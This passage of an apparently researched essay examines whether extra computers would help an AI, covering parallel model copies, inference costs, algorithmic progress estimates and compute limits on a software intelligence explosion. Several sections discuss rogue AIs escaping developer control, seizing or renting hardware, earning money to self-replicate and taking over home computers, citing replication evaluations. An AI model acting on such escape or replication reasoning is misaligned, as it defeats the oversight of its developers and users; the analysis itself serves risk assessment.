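Even 300 million copies help only to the extent that the work can be divided among them. Running more copies can make an occasional success reliable, but it helps little with problems far beyond the model's ability. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 make success almost certain. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, the 47,000 streams in the earlier example, making one attempt each, have less than a 5% chance of solving the problem.

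This arithmetic also overstates the benefit of running more copies. Copies of one model have the same parameters and tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, which is easy for a computer program with good tests or a proof that software can check, but not for a business plan. Taking a vote among the copies doesn't solve this, because it only finds their most common answer.

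Experiments with teams of AI agents, models that act by using tools such as a web browser, show that the benefit of adding agents depends on the task. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers, which could look up different things at the same time, scored 90% higher than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed much of the gain to that extra computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team under similar token budgets. The best team did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate questions. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task where each step depended on the one before.

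Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, saw both effects in one project. In February 2026 he described how 16 copies of Claude, working in parallel, had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and cost nearly $20,000 to produce. While it was failing many separate tests, each copy could work on a different one. But when the copies started trying to compile Linux, a single huge program, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Using 16 copies was then no better than using one, until Carlini found a way to divide the job.

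Copies that work this way exchange text instead of intermediate results, so slow connections would hardly hold them back. But the evidence from these teams covers dozens of agents at most, and nobody knows how well millions would coordinate.

### Computing power first, or ability first

The price of computing suggests that an AI must be able to do useful work before extra computers would help it much. People who fear that an AI will seize computers usually imagine the reverse, that it would seize them to become powerful. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output from Mistral Large 4. At 50 tokens a second, one stream of output produces 180,000 tokens an hour, which costs 38 cents, plus a charge for the text the model reads. An AI that could reliably do paid work worth a few dollars an hour could cover its own costs and rent more streams with the profit. A million stolen computers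 would be of little use to an AI that couldn't earn 38 cents an hour, because whatever it did with them would be worth very little.

Scattered machines are not the cheaper option either. Chen and colleagues use a rental price of 56 cents an hour for an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. Mistral Large 4 would need 20 of these cards, which would cost $11.20 an hour in total, and they would have to serve about 30 streams at once to match Mistral's price. Using stolen computers would avoid the rental cost but would not remove the delays.

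Cold Takes also argues that a capable AI could get hardware, since customers generally don't have to appear in person to rent a server and the AI could also work through human allies. Karnofsky thought the danger from a single AI might be greatest if people had kept human-level AI to a small part of the world's computers, since it would then have little competition for the rest. Where people already run AIs everywhere, a runaway copy has to compete for paid work with millions of legitimate copies of equally capable models, which lowers the price of that work.

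*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, considered AIs that escape their developers' control, earn money and spend it on running more copies. It found no decisive barrier to their multiplying on a large scale once they could do all this. *RepliBench* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the models of early 2025 could do many of the separate tasks involved but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. By the end of that year, the institute put the best models' success rate on such tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. The tests are easier than real replication because they use simplified conditions, but the results also predate the models of 2026.

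Computing power could come first in a narrower case. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts make a given model somewhat more able, so an AI that falls just short of supporting itself might manage it with borrowed machines. As with hardware overhang, this is unlikely if the AI's makers have money, because they would already have rented the machines themselves. It is more plausible for a copied model whose new owner can afford to run it on only a few cards.

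## How far better algorithms can replace computing power

A pool of computers that is too small to train a certain model today may be large enough in a few years, even if nobody adds a machine, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. They call this algorithmic progress, a term that also covers better training data. In an early measurement from image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

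Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one number. It is the amount of computation that would have given the same result with the methods of an earlier base year:

- Effective compute = computation used × efficiency gain since the base year
- With a steady gain of g per year, a run of C FLOP after t years has an effective compute of C × gᵗ

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have two years earlier. Hernandez and Brown warned that such figures leave out the progress that first made a result possible. Before AlexNet, matching its performance might have taken an enormous amount of computation, and nobody could observe how fast that amount was falling.

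### Estimates from published models

Retraining ten years of language models at full size would cost too much, so most estimates use what developers have reported about existing models. Researchers collect each model's training computation, release date and test results, then calculate how much less computation later models needed to reach the same score.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They started from the scaling law for parameters and data, and assumed that each year of progress multiplies a model's effective parameters and effective data by fixed factors. Training compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens, so the gain in effective compute is the product of the two gains. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every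 12, effective compute would double every 8.

Ho and Besiroglu's team estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain. The computation that developers actually used grew about a million-fold in the same period, and the team credited that growth with 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

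No pair of models in their data shows a gain near 22,000-fold. Better methods and larger runs also arrived together, so it is hard to tell which improved the results. The calculation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, and Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this might make the true rate up to nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

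A second estimate uses a wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed:

Score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. They found k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta used the same recipe for every size in a generation. k averaged 0.168, so ten times the computation raises the score by about 0.39. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year of that rise through computation alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much computation.

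The estimated gain from better algorithms depends heavily on k, which measures how much extra computation raises the score. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower k implies a larger gain because better algorithms must then account for more of the improvement. The estimates range from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

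Both estimates concern models near the frontier. A developer who wants to match an existing model may progress much faster, because others have shown that it is possible and often how to do it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, measures this using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least computation. The median slope is a 16-fold efficiency gain a year. A weighted average gives 60-fold, but the author chose the weights by judgment and expected only about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

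Trend lines like these are often based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two points implies that efficiency improves fivefold every month, which is 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, a year. Part of later models' scores may also come from training aimed at the tests.

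*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures progress by price. The cost of getting a given test score from leading models fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Among open models, where high profit margins matter less, the decline was about 3-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. These figures are for running models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate.

In early 2026 Ho raised his own best guess for algorithmic progress to 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, because he wanted to include post-training. Post-training is everything a developer does after the main training on text (pre-training), such as reinforcement learning. Over five years, 3-fold progress a year compounds to 243-fold, and 10-fold to 100,000-fold. At the higher rate, Grok 4's training run would be equivalent to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is half of Cotra's median for a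 brain-sized network with quick feedback. At the lower rate, it would be about 1/800 of that median.

Ho found one implication of his own estimate hard to believe. If training becomes 10 times more efficient each year, it became about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

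Experiments can show more directly where the gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold figure by ablation, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. They tested features such as how a network represents word order and the rule for adjusting its parameters. Most of these reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

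The improvements also overlapped, so all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate savings, including those from switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, hundreds of times less than 22,000-fold.

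The LSTMs and transformers in these experiments were very small, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues next examined whether the savings in computing power change with model size. For most improvements they didn't. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder to reach. Extending the trend gives a 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017.

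The rule for dividing computation between parameters and data had a similar effect. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in computation into a larger model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older rule wastes more computation as training runs get larger.

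At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives:

- Switching from LSTMs to transformers that follow the older rule: 352-fold
- Changing to the Chinchilla rule: 3.7-fold
- Everything else: 2.6-fold

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from running two ideas on ever larger computers, with new ideas contributing less each year than the trend suggests.

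The measured rate also depends on the starting point. The efficiency advantage of modern mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs appears to grow by 63% a year as developers use more computation, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Since typical training runs grew 4.1-fold a year, the 63% implies that a run ten times larger gets a little more than twice the benefit from replacing LSTMs with these models. If the next major idea behaved the same way, a run 24 times larger than another would get about three times the benefit.

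Scattered machines can still benefit from the gains already made. Gundlach and colleagues put total progress at only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but one H100 would finish a run of that size in ten seconds. Covenant-72B's training run was almost 50 million times larger, well past the point where the transformer's advantage is large. The disadvantage applies to future ideas that need frontier-sized runs before they show any benefit.

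The figures for 2023 also extrapolate by more than five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM experiments, as Epoch AI notes, stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar effort might have improved the LSTMs. The experiments did not test better data or post-training.

### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because most of the gain comes from better training text. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to synthetic text that other models write for training. Companies pay heavily for such material, and Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

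For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained each model with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. The newest text collection reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, while the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

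The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection started from a far larger part of the web, and its compilers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Using the newest text and recipe together reduced the computing power needed by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two separate savings would give 44-fold, which again suggests that separate savings overlap.

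Careful filtering may help large models less. They can absorb more mediocre text, and a strict filter leaves so little that the developer has to repeat it many times. Patel and Han also caution against dismissing the newer recipes, because they think such work mainly makes larger runs possible. Some changes keep the training of a very large model stable, for example, and others keep it from running out of memory. These changes make additional computing power more useful rather than replace it.

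For someone with a small pool of computing power, progress in data has an advantage over progress that depends on scale, because the text collections in this experiment are public and anyone can download one and benefit from the work that went into it. But most of the collections are selections from the same web archive, so this kind of progress will eventually run out unless synthetic text or new sources can extend it.

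### Copying a larger model and thinking for longer

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training computation.

Most of that saving depends on computation that somebody else has already done. When researchers count only the smaller model's training, distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency, but no one could have made the smaller model without first training the larger one. Synthetic text causes the same problem. Distillation also does little to help a developer surpass the teacher. If the largest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer can use distillation to approach its ability with much less, but not to make a 10²⁵ FLOP run outperform that model.

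Distillation is one reason catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its estimate. A group with a pool of home computers could benefit from this shortcut if it could get enough output from a stronger model, but its progress would then depend on the companies that trained that model.

Developers can also save training computation with reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to write out many steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that early reasoning models performed as well on science and mathematics tests as an ordinary model with about ten times as much pre-training. Roughly half of the benefit seems to come from the additional training, because the models also did better with their reasoning switched off.

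The other half requires extra computation every time someone uses the model. A 10,000-token chain of thought takes 20 times the computation of a 500-token answer, so part of the apparent saving is computation moved from training to inference. Scattered machines could handle that extra inference if it consists of many separate chains, but they would be slow at a single long one.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

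OpenAI used to increase training computation about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. OpenAI hasn't published either figure. GPT-5 was clearly the better model, with a combined capability score of 2.65 against GPT-4.5's 2.09.

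Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. Then the methods behind reasoning models made additional post-training unusually valuable. Epoch AI illustrates this with rough costs:

- Older approach: $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training
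- Newer approach: $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, for the same performance

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models are slower to experiment on and the right training problems take months to prepare. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

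The case shows that a better method can beat a larger training run, but it is weaker evidence that AI developers need less computing power. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and it thinks developing GPT-5, including all the experiments, probably took more computing power than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, to about $9 billion.

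The gain may also have been temporary. Expanding post-training took little computing power at first because it started so small. By one estimate, developers could increase it tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon take up much of the budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5. Scattered machines also handle reinforcement learning better than other kinds of training, so a lasting shift toward it would help them more than another increase in pre-training.

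### How long a smaller run needs to catch up

At its highest published speed, Folding@home could have done 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about 24 times less than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4. If methods improve by a factor g each year, a run of the smaller size becomes as good as the larger one after ln(24) ÷ ln(g) years. The last column shows how large the biggest training run would be by then, if such runs keep growing fivefold a year:

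| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years to match Grok 4 | Largest run by then, relative to Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction | 4.3 | 970 times |
| 3-fold | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.9 | 100 times |
| 6-fold | Combined test scores | 1.8 | 17 times |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 1.4 | 9 times |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average for catching up | 0.8 | 3.5 times |

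A volunteer project would be following others, so the catch-up rates are more relevant if the leading methods are public or the project can distill from a strong model. The calculation also assumes the pool runs at full speed and loses nothing to slow connections. At 30% utilization the gap is 80-fold, which would take four years to close at 3-fold a year or about thirteen months at 60-fold a year.

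Experience with decentralized training has been less encouraging. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released almost three years earlier, and used a little over half as much computation. At the average rate of algorithmic progress, 3-fold a year, about a twentieth should have been enough. This is only one test, and the organizers were trying to show that such a run could work, so they may not have used the most efficient recipe. But it shows that a decentralized project doesn't automatically achieve the average rate.

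The years in the table also apply only to a fixed target. A better method that everyone adopts helps small and large runs alike, so a pool that stays the same size still falls behind the frontier by another factor of five each year. Public figures don't currently show that growth at the frontier, because Grok 4's run is still the largest known. If the danger begins at a certain level of ability, the pool's falling behind offers little protection, because the amount of hardware needed to reach that level keeps dropping.

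## Whether computing power limits AI research itself

A given ability needs less hardware each year because researchers keep finding better methods. They usually test those methods by training models, which itself takes computing power. AI systems already do some of this research. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that uses language models to design algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

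If AI systems did all AI research using a fixed stock of chips, each better algorithm would let those chips run more or better AI researchers, who might then find the next one sooner. People call a runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion, because it needs no new hardware. An AI in a runaway loop like this would have little use for other people's computers. But if the AI researchers soon had more ideas than they had the computing power to test, a pool of idle machines might be valuable to them.

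### How far labor can replace computing power

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. Whitfill and Wu chose one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is the effective research effort.
- K is the computing power available for research.
- L is cognitive labor, whether people or AIs supply it.
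- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes.

Two examples show how strongly σ affects output. Both weight the inputs equally (γ = 0.5) and hold computing power at 1, so output is 1 when labor is also 1.

- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and F = 2 ÷ (1 + 1/L). A hundred times the labor raises output to 1.98, and unlimited labor raises it only to 2.
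- If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5√L)². A hundred times the labor raises output to 5.5², or about 30, and there is no ceiling.

In the borderline case of σ = 1, output grows as the square root of labor, so a hundredfold increase gives a tenfold gain.

Faster research doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the easiest improvements come first. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as θ × A^φ × F^λ. Here A is the quality of existing algorithms, θ is a scaling constant, and φ describes how existing quality affects further progress. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If AIs can fully replace human researchers, better algorithms also increase L, and an explosion requires:

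- φ > 1, if σ is below 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, if σ equals 1
- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1

The condition for complements, φ above 1, is very demanding. It would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. They consider the condition for substitutes at least possible.

### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to wages and the price of computing. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. If a company minimizes its costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing should lead it to use σ% more computing power per employee.

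Computing became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (0.66 by a second method based on simulation). On this estimate, labor and computing power are good substitutes.

But a small experiment may reveal little about a very large model, so researchers may need bigger experiments as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which they replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

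E = x × research computation ÷ training computation

x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth the size of the largest gives reliable results, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

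The two estimates give different answers because they use different prices. A single FLOP became much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages, because the largest training runs grew so quickly. In both estimates, computing took a growing share of the companies' spending. This means the companies were choosing to use more of something cheap if its price was falling, but paying more for something they couldn't easily replace if its price was rising.

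The data are too weak to show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was a third of its training spending and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The first estimate isn't secure either. It fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently, which is below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

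### The case for a late bottleneck

Other industries offer a rough guide to σ. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that a value this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Tom Davidson answered this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. He calculated how much unlimited labor could speed up progress on fixed hardware, again with equal weights:

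| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson understood most economic estimates to imply a limit between 2 and 100. He thought a limit below 10 was implausible, because researchers with almost unlimited labor could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of their software. A washing machine factory has far fewer such opportunities.

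He also doubted that the economic estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while AI might increase research labor by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Over longer periods, economists find higher values of σ, perhaps because companies learn to organize their work around whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggested that fast-thinking AIs might reorganize research in days or weeks.

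Davidson's reply about experiments matters most for the second estimate. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that ability on the same chips, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A skeptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs matter. Davidson replied that the world's capacity for such experiments had shrunk over the previous ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he saw no sign that it had.

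The last ten years count against a σ near zero, but they are weaker evidence that progress would continue on fixed hardware. If much of the measured progress came from running transformers on larger and larger computers, as Gundlach and colleagues found, laboratories that stopped adding chips would lose part of that progress.

Davidson defined an explosion as effective compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He concluded that σ for AI research probably lies between 0.83 and 1, so computing power would restrict progress only in the later stages of an explosion. On his formula, a thousandfold increase in labor makes research about 10 times faster if σ is 0.83 and 32 times faster if it is 1. With a 100,000-fold increase, the figures are 20 and 316. The two values of σ already give a threefold difference in speed in what he calls the early stages, but even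 a tenfold acceleration would be enormous. He put the chance of an explosion despite limited computing power at 10–40%.

Computing power can prevent an explosion even when it sets no ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) considered the borderline case of σ = 1 and gave computing power a weight of about two-thirds. If the number of chips is fixed, only the remaining third of the research input can grow. This cuts the return on research to about a third, which is below the level needed for progress to keep accelerating. They proposed giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each team achieves, which would provide much better evidence than company accounts.

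Time may also limit AI research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, in which an AI helps build a better one. Growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. If every cycle includes a training run lasting months, faster thinking alone cannot shorten it enough, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

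### Cheaper and more capable AI researchers

Whitfill and Wu's formula treats all cognitive labor as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can equal a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to this. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than he does. The paper therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress:

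- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

A model counts as more efficient if it writes better code at the same cost, and as more capable if it can do a task that only people could do before.

An explosion requires AI both to learn new tasks and to need less computing power for each task. If AI needs less computing power but learns no new tasks, the tasks that humans still do limit research output. With the paper's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, an AI that can do half of them can raise output at most about sixfold, however little computing power it needs. If it can do nine-tenths of them, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much computing power as before, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work,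 and the total number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

Progress keeps accelerating in this model if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both AI efficiency and the limit set by human tasks. Tadepalli estimated the returns from past growth rates, where anything above 1 is enough:

- Efficiency: 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.
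- Capability: 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 METR test tasks, the paper infers that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This inference is bold because METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, not to represent the work of laboratory staff. Long projects with no clear score may make up a larger share of real research than of the test tasks.

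Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, and only the efficiency condition in 7%. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The result was most sensitive to how quickly AI becomes more efficient. Explosions occurred in 0% of the slowest fifth of simulations by this measure and 85% of the fastest fifth.

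This model includes only the computing power needed to run the AI researchers. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the chips for experiments and for training new models, so the 49% assumes that testing an idea takes no computing power. Adding a shortage of experiments to the model would lower the figure. Tadepalli also leaves out an explosion driven by AIs with better research judgment than any human, and that judgment might make each experiment more valuable.

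### What laboratories spend on experiments

Laboratories' budgets show how much they currently rely on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. It estimated the cost of the final runs for models released between April 2024 and March 2025 and compared it with reports of the company's total computing expenses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had recently gone public.

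The Chinese figures are useful because these companies can borrow ideas from the leaders they follow. Epoch AI notes that they still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so even when they know about a rival's idea, they have to work to make it succeed.

These estimates also show the uncertainty in Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research used a third as much computation as training. Epoch AI's split for OpenAI implies that experiments used about nine times as much as final training runs. The press report behind Whitfill and Wu's lower figure may have counted many experimental runs as training. Their estimates do not depend on the size of this ratio, but they would be affected if the ratio changed over time.

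Large budgets for experiments reflect today's prices, including the high cost of scarce skilled researchers, and don't prove that research would stall without more chips. If AI made research labor almost free, a laboratory could plan each experiment far more carefully. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, nevertheless projected that a leading company with automated research would use about 35% of its computing power for experiments and only 5–10% for running the AI researchers.

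Companies have started to use more of their chips to run AI workers. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The importance of this is hard to judge without the starting share, since it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strong the whole feedback loop is today. Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's nine authors, and it calls their earlier estimates of σ inconclusive. The group asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. This happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

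- The return on research. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- The response of AI ability to better algorithms. This is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.
- The response of research effort to AI ability. Nobody has measured this directly.

The missing number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one additional point on the index would have to increase research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

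Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would mean only 2–4% per point.

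On this evidence, the loop was not strong enough to sustain an acceleration over that period. But 9% is an average, and the latest points have probably added more than the earlier ones, because AI can now do longer and more complicated work. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the link between AI ability and algorithmic progress was the most uncertain part of the model. They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

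Training could become a bottleneck even if experiments don't. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as able, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing unless T also rises. They add that researchers may have found algorithms that help only on larger computers because they expected to have such computers, and might have found others if their hardware had stayed the same.

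The stock of chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and AI companies can use their revenue to buy more. A shortage of experiments would therefore make progress depend more on the supply of new chips, but progress wouldn't stop.

### Experiments on scattered machines

Scattered computers could work well for running many small experiments. Patel and Han's comparisons of training recipes used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. An RTX 4090 at 30% utilization would finish a run that size in under five days, and 280,000 of them could test 280,000 variations in the same time. Each machine would download the program and training text, work alone, and send back a few scores. The organizers could repeat the most promising runs on other machines to catch faults and fraud. A company might still refuse to use strangers' computers, because they would all contain its unpublished ideas.

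A near-frontier experiment with 1% of the computation of Grok 4's training run would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the computation used to train Covenant-72B over the internet. A single RTX 4090 would need more than 6,000 years, so many machines would have to train one model together, and slow connections make that difficult.

The value of a scattered pool for AI research therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is one fifty-millionth the size of Grok 4's. Researchers using home computers could have found most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, since the savings hardly depended on model size. Small experiments would also have shown that transformers beat the older LSTMs, and a series of them might have shown that the advantage grows with scale. But researchers needed much larger runs to confirm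 how far that trend continued. An AI that took over home computers could use them to search for better methods, but it would probably still need a data center to test the most promising ones at close to frontier scale.
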